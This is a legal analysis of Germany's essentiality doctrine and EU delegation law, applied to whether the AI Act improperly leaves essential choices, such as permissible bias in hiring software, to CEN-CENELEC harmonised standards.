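# Germany's essentiality doctrine (Wesentlichkeitstheorie) and the EU AI Act's use of standards bodies and codes of practice

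## What German constitutional law reserves to parliament

The EU AI Act, which the European Parliament and the Council of member-state ministers adopted in 2024, relies on three layers of rules. The first is the Act itself, which sets broad duties. For example, a company that markets a "high-risk" system, such as software for screening job applicants, must control the system's risks, use suitable data and let people supervise it. The second layer is harmonised standards, which are European standards that recognised standards bodies draft at the European Commission's request to support EU legislation. Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, draft the standards for the AI Act. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product meeting it also meets the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). The third layer is codes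 of practice, which are voluntary documents under Article 56 of the Act. They set out how providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and similar tools, can meet their duties. Much of the law's practical content is therefore in standards and codes on which no parliament has voted.

Under German constitutional law, the essentiality doctrine (*Wesentlichkeitstheorie*) requires parliament itself to decide matters essential to the exercise of fundamental rights. "Parliament" here means the Bundestag or the parliament of a German state (*Land*), depending on which has power over the subject. The part of a matter that parliament must settle in the statute and may not delegate is called the parliamentary reservation (*Parlamentsvorbehalt*). Whether the doctrine binds the EU is a separate question.

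No article of the Basic Law, the German constitution of 1949, states the doctrine explicitly. The Federal Constitutional Court has developed it since the 1970s. In its judgment on German spelling, the Court held that the legislature must take all essential decisions itself and may not leave them to other rule-makers (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 1998). The Court derives this partly from democracy, because voters elect parliament directly and parliament debates in public with an opposition present. It also relies on the rule of law, because citizens should be able to foresee what the state may do to them and courts need a text against which to check officials. The Court judges what is essential by reference to fundamental rights.

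A court applying the doctrine asks whether parliament must legislate on a matter and, if so, how much detail the statute must contain. The required level of detail, which German lawyers call regulatory density, rises with the importance of the matter. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), a decision on nuclear licensing, the Federal Constitutional Court used similar criteria for both questions. They were the subject of the rules and how intensely the rules affect people, especially their fundamental rights.

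The doctrine grew out of a rule in the constitutional monarchies of the nineteenth century that officials needed a statutory basis to interfere with a citizen's liberty or property. A statute that did little more than empower a minister to act could satisfy that rule. The rule also did not cover whole areas of state activity, including schools, because lawyers regarded them as internal business of the administration. The essentiality doctrine applies to those areas too, and it concerns what parliament actually decided as well as whether a statute exists.

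Article 80 of the Basic Law is a separate rule that lets a federal statute authorise the Federal Government, a federal minister or the Land governments to issue ordinances, provided that the statute itself specifies the content, purpose and extent of the power. It governs the form of a delegation to the executive, whereas the essentiality doctrine can rule out the delegation altogether, however precisely parliament has worded it. Article 80 also does not cover by-laws that self-governing bodies make for their own members, and the doctrine's first important case arose from such by-laws.

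### From specialist doctors to spelling

German doctors must belong to a regional medical chamber, a public-law body that regulates the profession. Two constitutional complaints challenged chamber rules that confined specialists to their own field and stopped them from using two specialist titles. The Federal Constitutional Court (1972) decided both on 9 May 1972 (BVerfGE 33, 125). It accepted that the Länder may let chambers make rules that bind their members. According to a July 1972 report in the medical journal Rheinisches Ärzteblatt, the Court praised professional self-government but wanted limits on it, so that someone could weigh the profession's interests against those of the general public. Land parliaments therefore had to lay down the "status-forming" rules on which specialisms exist, the minimum length of training, and how a doctor gains or loses recognition. The journal feared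 that this would intrude considerably on the chambers' work.

In a later case about a sports physician, a chamber of the Court again explained why parliament must make these rules. It described specialisation as close to choosing a profession, usually a decision for life, with its own patients and economic prospects (Federal Constitutional Court, 2000). Rules on specialisation decide who may enter a field, and established practitioners have their own interests in who does. The doctors in 1972 also won on proportionality, because a complete ban on double titles went further than health policy needed. The 1972 decision still let the professional chambers set the detail, provided their internal organisation reflected the range of interests they serve. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2017) later stated that condition in general terms for bodies with compulsory membership.

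The 1977 sex education decision, BVerfGE 47, 46, extended the doctrine from professional bodies to ministries. Hamburg's school authority had introduced sex education through administrative guidelines, without a specific statute, and parents objected. The Court held that the legislature had to decide whether to introduce it, because such teaching affects parents' right to bring up their children and the personality of the pupils. It made an exception for lessons that only pass on biological and other facts. The Court has since repeated the working definition from this case, that in areas touching fundamental rights, "essential" generally means essential for the realisation of those rights.

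The definition was harder to apply to nuclear power, where the important questions were also technical. Under section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act, the authorities could license a plant only if the operator took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". In December 1972 they granted a first partial construction permit for the SNR-300, a plutonium-fuelled fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. The higher administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia thought that parliament had to set more concrete criteria for such reactors, and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court. According to that court's Kalkar decision (1978), the federal government replied that the referring judges had stretched the essentiality doctrine too far.

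The Federal Constitutional Court ruled for the government. It held that whether to allow nuclear energy was a fundamental decision that only the legislature could make, because it affected citizens' freedom, equality and general living conditions. The legislature had made that decision in the Atomic Energy Act. The Act also covered fast breeders, so parliament did not have to declare separately that it accepted their risks. The Court also held that democracy does not give parliament a monopoly on important decisions, since the Basic Law assigns some of them to other organs. If new developments later called the original policy into question, the legislature might have a duty to reconsider it.

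On the wording of section 7, the Court compared three ways of tying a statute to technical knowledge:

- A statute may refer to "generally recognised technical rules". Officials and judges then only have to find out what most practitioners think, but the law lags behind the technology.
- It may refer to the "state of the art". General recognition no longer matters, so the law keeps up better, and courts have a harder time establishing the facts.
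- It may refer, like section 7, to existing scientific knowledge and technology, which pulls the required precautions along with the newest research.

All three use undefined legal terms, so parliament leaves officials, and judges if someone sues, to decide what the terms mean. The Court accepted this for nuclear licensing because fixed safety values in the statute would go out of date and protect people less well, whereas an open formula gave what it called a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". It also considered the executive better equipped than parliament to keep adjusting safety measures.

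That left the residual risk, the possibility of an accident that nobody can exclude with certainty. The Court read the Act as tolerating no residual *damage* from a plant but permitting a licence despite a remaining *probability* of damage. That probability had to be as low as possible, and lower still where the possible harm was more serious. Parliament did not have to define the kinds of risk or the factors behind them, and could leave the executive to decide which risks to accept, within the Act's protective purpose. Legal writers then struggled with the concept. Marburger (1981), writing on nuclear licensing, complained that the literature used a deplorable variety of terms and doubted that the finer distinctions had made anything clearer.

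Kalkar is therefore an awkward precedent for anyone who wants to use the doctrine against technical regulation, because one open-ended clause satisfied the doctrine even on a very serious subject. The case helps such a critic only in that public officials filled the gap and courts could review what they did.

In 1998 the Court ruled on a far less dangerous but far more hotly disputed matter, the reform of German spelling. The education ministers of the Länder had agreed on new rules, and Schleswig-Holstein's ministry introduced them in schools by circular. Two parents complained that parliament should have decided. Citizens' initiatives campaigned against the reform, the large German-language news agencies declined to adopt it for the time being, and opponents forced referendums in several Länder. The Court rejected the complaint (BVerfGE 98, 218), unanimously according to a Bundestag paper,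 holding that the general teaching aims in the Land's school act were a sufficient basis.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht, citing Kalkar, held that political controversy does not by itself make a question essential. The deciding factor was the spelling reform's effect on parents' right to bring up their children. Apart from the changes to the letter ß, the reform altered about 0.5 per cent of the vocabulary. People who kept the old spelling and people who learned the new one could still read each other's writing. Until at least the end of July 2005, teachers would mark old spellings as outdated rather than wrong. Spelling lessons also taught value-free knowledge, close to the facts that the Court had exempted from its sex education ruling. The Court further reasoned that separation of powers serves to place each decision with the organ best equipped to get it right, and that reserving every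 decision to parliament would defeat that purpose.

### Is "essential" too vague?

The main objection to the doctrine is that nobody can predict what a court will find essential. The spelling dispute supports this objection. By 24 August 1997, administrative court rulings were split three to three, according to Jungle World's *Rechtschreibreform* (1997), a report in a Berlin weekly. The reform could go ahead in Thuringia, Rhineland-Palatinate and Schleswig-Holstein, but not in Hesse, Lower Saxony or Saxony, where judges in Dresden had just demanded a statute. All these courts were dealing with the same ministers' agreement and the same Constitutional Court precedents. In Kalkar, too, experienced judges and the Constitutional Court read the doctrine in opposite ways.

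Defenders can answer that the vagueness has limits. The Court has held that controversy alone does not make a statute necessary, and it has tied the test to fundamental rights and how intensely a measure affects them. It has also said that one can judge the need for a statute only by looking at the particular field. The same is true of proportionality, which hardly anyone proposes to abandon for that reason. The doctrine does give an answer in clear cases, such as that a ministry could not have introduced nuclear power by circular.

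This answer is more helpful for deciding whether parliament must act than for deciding how detailed a statute must be. The state lost the sex education case, where parliament had not taken the decision at all, but won Kalkar and the spelling case, where parliament had legislated in general terms. The data analysis ruling of 2023 shows that a statute must do more than address the basic question where the interference with rights is serious, although the earlier decisions alone might suggest that almost any statute that addresses it is enough.

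### References to private standards

A legislature short of time or expertise can also have its statute refer to a text written by another body. If the statute names a fixed version, German lawyers call this a static reference. It causes few constitutional problems because parliament could read what it was adopting. A dynamic reference adopts whatever version is current, so the other body can change the content of the law without a vote in parliament.

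The spelling judgment contains an example. In 1955 the education ministers declared that, in cases of doubt, schools should follow the spellings in the current Duden, a dictionary from a private publisher. The Bundesverfassungsgericht observed that when the dictionary's editors admitted a new spelling, it changed from an error into the norm. The judges mentioned this to show that the state had long shaped spelling, and they did not rule on whether the arrangement was lawful.

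German constitutional law allows dynamic references within limits. Since a 1978 decision on notary fees (BVerfGE 47, 285), the Court has measured them against democracy, the rule of law and the federal order, and the limits are stricter where a rule restricts fundamental rights. In a 1983 case about miners' benefits that depended on collective agreements (BVerfGE 64, 208), it added that the legislature may not subject citizens without limit to rules made by bodies that have no democratic mandate and to which those citizens do not belong. A private standards organisation fits that description for most of the people its standards affect. A statute would conflict with this case law if it made the current version of a private safety standard binding on everyone and that standard determined how much danger third parties had to accept.

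Courts are more permissive when a standard serves only as evidence. If a statute requires compliance with the generally recognised rules of technology, a judge may consult a standard from DIN, the German standards institute, to find out what those rules are, but the binding norm is still the one parliament wrote. A party can show that the standard is out of date or was never good enough, and the judge can depart from it. Judges have reason to keep that freedom. In a 1987 case about road noise, the Federal Administrative Court warned that DIN standards are also agreements among interested parties who want to influence the market, and that they are not as neutral as court-appointed experts must be.

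A rebuttable presumption goes further, because a company that follows the standard does not have to prove compliance in some other way. Under section 49 of the Energy Industry Act, for example, an electrical installation is presumed to satisfy the recognised rules of technology if it follows the technical rules of the VDE, the German association of electrical engineers. Such presumptions are treated more leniently for the same reason as before. The statutory duty still applies, an operator may meet it by other means, and an authority or a claimant may prove that the standard falls short. But if nobody outside the industry has the data or the money to rebut the presumption, the standard has much the same effect in practice as a binding rule.

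### Police software and the division of rule-making

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), a judgment on police software, gives the most detailed guidance on how parliament may share technical rule-making with others. Hesse bought the Gotham system from the American company Palantir in 2017 and ran it under the name hessenDATA. It linked previously separate police databases and let officers search across them. A statute followed in 2018. By the time of the hearing, 2,099 people had access, and the police used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year, some 12,000 of them as a precaution against future crimes rather than to avert an existing danger. Hamburg had enacted a near copy of the statute but never applied it.

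The Court found that the provisions on precautionary use violated the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to control the use of their own data. The provisions placed almost no limits on the data or the methods, even though they let the police act before any identifiable danger had arisen. The Court declared Hamburg's provision void and let Hesse's continue, under strict conditions, until 30 September 2023 at the latest.

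A legislature that wants to permit analysis this early has to make the interference milder by restricting data and methods, and the judgment assigns the necessary rules piece by piece:

| Subject | What parliament must put in the statute | What it may leave to the administration |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Which ones the police may feed into the platform, and how far automatically | Further criteria, in published delegated legislation, if the statute has no exhaustive list |
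| Access | Limits to particular, qualified officers and to grounds named in the statute | Technical details |
| Data from home surveillance and remote searches of computers | A ban on precautionary use | How to label or separate such data |
| Methods | An express exclusion of self-learning systems, and basic limits on automation | The detailed design of the analysis |

The Federal Constitutional Court allowed the authorities to make the rules in the right-hand column themselves because these rules are unusually technical, need frequent updating and would be impractical to set out in detail in a statute. But the authorities must formulate the rules in general terms, document them and publish them in a form that the statute specifies. Publication matters more here than elsewhere because people seldom learn that the software has analysed their data. They therefore rarely go to court, so judges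 have few chances to refine a vague power case by case. Data protection officers have to do part of that work, and they need published rules to check against.

The ruling left three questions open, which limits how far it can be applied to other technology. The Court did not decide whether parliament would have to impose the same restrictions if it allowed the software to be used only against an identifiable danger. It also did not examine whether the procedural safeguards were adequate for artificial intelligence, because the complainants had not argued the point sufficiently. It may get another chance, since the GFF, the civil liberties group behind the 2023 case, reports two further complaints pending, against the rules in Bavaria and the current ones in Hesse. Finally, the ruling concerned delegation to public authorities only, so the judges did not have to decide what a statute must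 contain if a private association writes the technical detail.

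## Whether the doctrine reaches EU law

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in Germany without a German statute. A German court would therefore not ordinarily test it against the essentiality doctrine. Article 23 of the Basic Law lets Germany transfer sovereign powers to the EU. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 27 April 2021* (2021) explains that EU law then takes precedence over conflicting German law, including, in principle, the constitution. When EU law fully determines an official act, German courts normally review the act against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights rather than the fundamental rights of the Basic Law.

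To decide whether EU law fully determines a matter, the Federal Constitutional Court asks whether the particular provision allows for different national value judgments or is meant to apply uniformly. The type of instrument does not settle this, because even a regulation can leave member states a choice. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its presumption of conformity apply in the same way in every member state, so they almost certainly fall outside ordinary German review. It makes little difference that the essentiality doctrine is a rule about parliament and not a fundamental right, since the precedence of EU law covers other constitutional guarantees too.

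The exceptions are narrow. German fundamental rights apply only if EU protection falls below what the Basic Law treats as indispensable. The Court assumes that it currently does not, and anyone who argues otherwise has to substantiate the claim in detail. The Court also reviews whether EU institutions have acted beyond their powers (*ultra vires*). Its 2010 *Honeywell* decision limited this review to manifest breaches that shift power significantly from the member states to the EU, and required that the EU's Court of Justice be allowed to rule first. The German court found such a breach in 2020, over the European Central Bank's bond purchases. A complaint that the AI Act leaves too much to CEN and CENELEC fits this test badly, because the alleged shift of power is from the EU legislature to private associations. The member states lose no more power than they would under a more detailed Act.

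Identity review protects the part of the Basic Law that even a constitutional amendment may not affect, including human dignity and the basic principles of democracy. The closest precedent is the 2019 judgment on the European banking union, in which the complainants objected to the powers of independent EU bodies over banks. The judges accepted that such independence lowers democratic legitimacy and needs a special justification, but they found no violation, partly because parliaments and courts could still hold the bodies to account. A standards association is further removed from parliamentary control than an EU agency, so the precedent does not settle the matter. Still, missing detail in a law on AI products is far less serious than the loss of democracy's basic principles.

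A German judge who doubts that the AI Act is valid can refer the question to the Court of Justice, which alone can declare an EU act invalid. The Court would then apply EU law.

The doctrine does bind German parliaments wherever the AI Act leaves them a choice. Germany's implementing statute has to satisfy it, for example when the statute gives inspectors powers that EU law has not already fixed. Police use of AI is a stronger example, because Article 5 of the Act bans the police from identifying people in public places in real time by their faces or other biometric features, with a few exceptions that each member state can choose to allow in its own law. If Germany wants those exceptions, parliament has to write the rules, probably in as much detail as the 2023 ruling on police data analysis required.

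### Essential elements and outside bodies

EU law has a similar rule. Under Article 290 TFEU, a legislative act may give the Commission power to supplement or amend the act's non-essential elements. The act must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power, much as Article 80 of the Basic Law requires for German ordinances. Only the EU legislature, normally the European Parliament and the Council acting together, may decide the essential elements.

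The leading authority on what counts as essential is *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10), decided by the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice of the European Union in September 2012. The case arose under an older procedure that also distinguished essential from non-essential elements. The Schengen Borders Code, the EU's law on border control, allowed additional measures on border surveillance as long as they affected only non-essential elements. On that basis the Council adopted rules for sea operations coordinated by Frontex, the EU border agency. The rules let border guards stop, board, search and seize ships, and take the people on board to a third country. The European Parliament did not oppose the rules when it had the chance, but then sued.

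The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the Council's argument that the legislature itself decides what is essential. It held that the answer depends on objective factors that judges can review, taking into account the features of the field. The Court treated the guards' powers as essential for two reasons. First, granting them required weighing conflicting interests, including those of the ships' flag states, which was a political choice for the legislature. Second, the powers interfered with the fundamental rights of the people on board so much that the legislature had to be involved. The Code described the guards' duties only in abstract terms and contained no rules on what they could do to the ships or people they intercepted. The Court annulled the whole decision but kept its rules in force until new ones replaced them.

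The annulled decision included "guidelines" that the Council had labelled non-binding. The Court annulled them despite the label because they formed part of an operational plan that participants had to follow. This reasoning only partly supports critics of standards. It shows that a non-binding label is not decisive, but a company does not have to follow a harmonised standard in the way that a Frontex unit had to follow its plan.

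The 2012 judgment made the test more demanding. In a 1992 case on farm subsidies (C-240/90), the Court had called rules essential only if they gave concrete shape to the basic guidelines of Community policy, and it let the Commission set penalties for farmers. After the 2012 ruling, the Council's lawyers took three weeks to brief the member states' ambassadors on essential and non-essential elements, in *Judgment of the Court of Justice of 5 September 2012* (Council of the European Union, 2012).

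Article 290 mentions only the Commission. The starting point for outside bodies is *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment about a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had left two bodies under Belgian private law to run the scheme. The Court of Justice held that an institution may not hand over discretion wide enough to make policy, because responsibility would then pass to someone else. According to Hofmann's *The Incorporation of Global Standards into the EU as a 'Regulatory Union'*, an institution may still expressly delegate clearly defined executive powers, under strict supervision and with the same obligations that would bind the institution itself.

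The Court has since applied *Meroni* less strictly to public agencies. In 2014 (C-270/12) it let the EU's securities regulator restrict short selling in emergencies, although neither Article 290 nor Article 291, on implementing measures, mentions agencies. The legislature had set detailed conditions, and courts could review the regulator's decisions. A delegation can therefore be lawful even if the Treaty does not mention that kind of body, but the limits on delegation still apply.

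| | German doctrine | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must decide | The Bundestag or a Land parliament, by statute | The EU legislature, normally the Parliament and the Council together |
| What is essential | What matters for the exercise of fundamental rights; controversy alone is not enough | Political choices between conflicting interests, and serious interference with fundamental rights |
| How much detail | More as the effect on rights grows | No general scale, but the basic act must contain the essential rules |
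| How courts review | Judges decide what is essential, and often accept open wording | Judges decide by objective factors, and seldom annul on this ground |

The EU test may suit a critic of the AI Act better than the German one. It covers political choices as well as interference with rights. It also seems stricter about abstract wording, since the Borders Code was too abstract to pass it, while an open clause on nuclear safety passed the German test in *Kalkar*. But the Frontex rules let officials use force against people at sea, which interferes with rights much more directly than a technical document about software does.

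Palumbo (2025), in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, reads the *Meroni* and Article 290 cases together, including a 2025 ruling of the EU's General Court (T-781/22), and applies them to the AI Act's rules on "systemic risks" from the most powerful general-purpose models. Under these rules, companies and the Commission have to interpret contested values, such as public security, and balance them against fundamental rights. Palumbo thinks this risks giving them political discretion that belongs to the legislature. The argument rests on EU case law, not the German doctrine, and concerns companies and the Commission rather than standards bodies.

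Anyone who applies the German doctrine to the EU also has to explain why it fits there. German courts justify it partly by pointing to a directly elected parliament, whereas in the EU national ministers share legislative power. In *The Lazy Legislature*, Mast and Ollig (2023) criticise a similar borrowing in a debate about EU laws that refer online platforms to Charter rights. They call arguments from national state theory foreign to EU law unless they are adapted to the Union's own features. The same warning applies to an essentiality argument about standards, although Mast and Ollig do not discuss one.

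### Private standards before the Court of Justice

In 2005 an Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, put up a building that cracked because the floor material was poor. The repairs cost €1.6 million, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-613/14, James Elliott Construction*. The builder sued the supplier, Irish Asphalt, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for crushed stone written by CEN. The Irish court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the standard. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2016) held that it could, because the standard formed part of EU law. Although a private body had drafted it, the Commission had initiated and monitored the work, and publication of the standard's reference in the Official Journal gave it legal effects. The Court added that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind Irish judges when they decided whether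 the stone was of merchantable quality under sales law.

The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had wanted to treat harmonised standards as acts of the EU institutions (RENFORCE Blog, 2017), but the judges did not adopt that classification. They also did not ask whether the EU could lawfully entrust the task to CEN, a question Medzmariashvili had raised in *Opening the ECJ's Door to Harmonised European Standards* while the case was pending. The ruling still unsettled people in the field. In *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*, van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017) described a serious crisis of faith in the idea that standards were voluntary and outside EU law. The Commission began publishing references to standards through formal implementing decisions, which Hofmann takes as a sign that it now sees standards as more binding.

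*Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20, 2022) concerned a stricter arrangement, because the EU had made private standards compulsory. The Tobacco Products Directive caps the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes may emit, and requires manufacturers to measure them by methods from ISO, the international standards organisation. A Dutch foundation against youth smoking and 14 other organisations asked the authorities to enforce the caps, arguing that smokers cover part of the filter and so inhale more than the ISO method measures. The Court upheld the directive's reference to ISO. Debrecen Sun's *Filter cigarettes* reports that the Court also held that the method bound manufacturers but not the public generally, because the EU had not published it in the Official Journal.

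The Court accepted that the legislature may refer to technical standards if the reference is clear, precise and predictable. It did not regard the tobacco industry's part in ISO's work as a reason to strike the rule down. This is the closest the Court has come to the delegation problem, and it treated the matter mainly as one of legal certainty and publication. A German court might have asked whether the legislature had left an essential decision to ISO. The directive cites the ISO standards by number without fixing an edition, which looks like a dynamic reference, and the choice of method affects how much tar a lawful cigarette can deliver.

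Publication was also the issue in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024). Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused, and the General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in March 2024, as Agence Europe reported. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards form part of EU law, owing to their legal effects, and people need to be able to read the law that affects them. The Court did not decide whether copyright in standards exists, and its reasoning does not depend on whether a private body should have written them.

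ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, then sued the Commission. They complain, among other things, that the Commission failed to consult them and did not separately assess the public interest in disclosing international standards (*Case T-631/24*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). Both have a lot at stake, because almost 33 per cent of CEN's publications come from ISO and 73 per cent of CENELEC's come from the IEC (Gornet and Maxwell, *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, 2024).

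In 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the Dutch cigarette case for a second time. After the first ruling, the Rotterdam court had held that the ISO method did not bind the foundation and did not comply with the directive. On appeal, a higher Dutch court asked whether this could be right when the foundation had obtained the standards. According to the Court of Justice's press release on the judgment of 21 April (C-155/24), *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), access to the standards must be general, effective, free of charge and non-discriminatory, and the EU must pay for it. But because the foundation had seen the standards, it could not insist on a different method. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the ruling and stressed that the Court had again left copyright undecided.

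The 2026 result is discouraging for critics of delegation. The foundation won the right to read ISO's method, but not to demand a different one. Better access makes a standard easier to criticise, but it does not give an elected body the power to decide.

### Is a harmonised standard a delegation at all?

Defenders of the present system can argue that no one has delegated any power. As with the German presumptions, a company may ignore the standard and meet its duty under the AI Act by other means. Article 290 also concerns powers that the legislature gives to the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC cannot issue binding EU acts. *James Elliott* is compatible with this argument if the phrase "part of Union law" concerns only the Court's jurisdiction to answer questions from national courts, as the *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) reads it.

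Critics answer that the choice is mostly theoretical. Hofmann calls harmonised standards *de facto* binding, since developing another solution usually takes time and money, and a member state can rebut the presumption only through a special safeguard procedure. The state also may not impose extra requirements on a product that the standard covers. Gornet and Maxwell similarly conclude that following the standards is nearly obligatory for companies that want to stay competitive. In *Fra.bo* (2012), the Court applied the EU's rules on free movement of goods to a private German association for gas and water, even though its certification was formally voluntary. An Italian maker of copper fittings had lost its certificate from the association. German law presumed that certified products complied, so the association in effect controlled access to the market.

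Under the AI Act, the pressure to follow harmonised standards depends on the product. Providers of biometric systems have a considerable incentive, because they may check their own compliance if they follow the standards in full and otherwise need an outside assessor. Providers of recruitment software and most other listed high-risk systems check their own compliance either way, so for them the main incentive is the presumption of conformity.

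The argument from the wording of Article 290 is weaker than it looks, because *Meroni* concerned private bodies and it would be odd if the legislature could leave a political choice to a private association but not to the Commission. Hofmann applies *Meroni* to the standards bodies by analogy and thinks the system appears to meet its criteria, although gaps in oversight may need attention. The Court has not confirmed the analogy. *The legal classification of harmonised European standards*, a German article on the recent rulings, concludes that the legal position of standards is still unclear.

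Even if the Court found a delegation, it could still uphold the AI Act. It could hold that the Act already contains the essential rules, as the German judges held of the Atomic Energy Act, and that the standards supply only technical detail. A challenger would have to identify a political choice that CEN and CENELEC make in the standards, such as how much more often a hiring system may wrongly reject women than men.

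## The case against leaving AI requirements to harmonised standards

A harmonised standard for the AI Act starts with a request from the Commission under Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation. The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023, before the legislature adopted the Act, and replaced that request in 2025. The two associations had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts appointed by national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, write the drafts in the committee's working groups.

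Commission officials attend the meetings and explain the law, but they have no vote and do not draft. The Commission described their role in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Seven officials were registered as observers, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act's implementation. CEN and CENELEC also report to the Commission every six months. When a draft is ready, the national bodies examine it in an enquiry, and outsiders can comment too. The Commission assesses the finished standard against the Act and the request, and cites it in the Official Journal if satisfied.

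### Late standards and a later law

EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers, was the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission had cited it.

Other standards were further behind. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for enquiry in May. The draft on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, reached that stage on 28 May, more than 15 months after its due date. Its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, listed publication for May 2027, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* listed the cybersecurity standard for January 2027. According to a Luxembourg fact sheet from Portail Qualité,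 JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 in development, but the published ones include background reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, so the total is a poor guide to how much of the Act they cover.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). One measure was to let a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. This may save time, but it also leaves the drafting to fewer people.

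The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements because standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. For listed uses such as recruitment, the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

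Systems on the market before the new date are exempt from the requirements unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore launch a recruitment program in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to private employers. Under the regulation, the Commission must also request more standards to help companies comply with the AI Act and older product laws together. Parliament and the Council voted for the postponement and are accountable for it, but a private committee's timetable helped determine when people would receive the Act's protection.

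### The argument in four premises

Critics have attacked this arrangement on several grounds. Ebers, in *Standardizing Artificial Intelligence*, objected to the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act because ethical and legal decisions need a political debate involving the whole of society. Tretow (2026), in *Die Prüfungskompetenz der Europäischen Kommission bei der Veröffentlichung von harmonisierten Normen*, sees a democratic deficit when private organisations act as quasi-legislators. Neither relies on the German essentiality doctrine. A reconstruction that does would run as follows:

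1. The legislature must itself make the choices that are essential to fundamental rights.
2. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems, leave such choices open.
3. In practice, harmonised standards settle them.
4. No accountable public body takes responsibility for the result.

EU law has its own version of the rule about essential choices in Article 290 TFEU, although the Court of Justice has not applied it to standards bodies. The rule also needs a justification that suits the EU, where Parliament cannot propose laws. Tretow argues that the EU was never designed to tie every decision closely to the voters, and that it gains much of its legitimacy from set procedures and rule-bound institutions, both of which private rule-making bypasses. This justification does not rely on German ideas about parliament, but it supports a weaker demand. If legitimacy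 comes from procedure, a better procedure for standards might be enough, without a vote in Parliament.

### What the Act leaves open

Articles 9 to 15 contain many terms that somebody has to define. A provider must reduce risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable", achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and make the system "sufficiently transparent". Ebers complained that the proposal did not specify which forms of bias it prohibited or how providers should reduce them. The final Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them, but it does not specify how much bias is permitted.

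In an invented case, an employer has 100 places and 200 applicants, half of them men and half women. Sixty of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. The employer's software can identify the qualified applicants without error.

| | Select exactly the qualified | Select 50 men and 50 women |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate for men | 60% | 50% |
| Selection rate for women | 40% | 50% |
| Qualified men rejected | 0 | 10 |
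| Unqualified women selected | 0 | 10 |

Software can be called unbiased because it selects exactly the qualified candidates or because it selects men and women at equal rates. Even perfect software cannot do both here, because a smaller share of the women are qualified. If it selects exactly the qualified, a woman's chance of selection is two-thirds of a man's. If it selects equal numbers of men and women, every qualified woman gets a place but only five in six qualified men do.

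EU equality law already narrows the choice. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that gave posts to less qualified candidates of the under-represented sex, so an employer would struggle to defend hiring unqualified women to equalise the numbers. But real software has to predict from past data who is qualified. If managers used to underrate women, the figures of 60 and 40 may themselves result from bias. Somebody has to decide how large a gap in selection rates a provider must investigate, and how much accuracy it should give up to narrow the gap.

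Employers know the job but have an interest in hiring cheaply. Judges usually see a case only after someone has lost an opportunity. A standards committee could set one rule for the whole market, but its technical expertise cannot establish how to share jobs fairly between men and women. That is a good reason for the legislature to choose the principle, which it could do without fixing a percentage. For example, it could require providers to report selection and error rates for each sex, and it could define which gaps need a justification. Experts should choose the statistical test for small samples.

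The legislature can write detailed rules on bias when it wants to. In a passage that the 2026 regulation widened, the Act sets six conditions for using sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. They even cover when the provider must delete the data. Providers therefore know much more about how they may look for bias than about how much of it they may leave.

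Open wording alone does not prove a breach of the essentiality doctrine. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted such wording for nuclear safety in *Kalkar*, but in that case public officials decided what it required.

### Who fills the gap

Although harmonised standards are formally voluntary, Ebers regards the standards bodies as rule-makers, mainly because member states must accept systems that follow the standards. The 2026 regulation also puts pressure on some manufacturers to follow standards. Certain product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. If the product is a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer may now use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. Providers of recruitment software remain under less pressure to follow standards.

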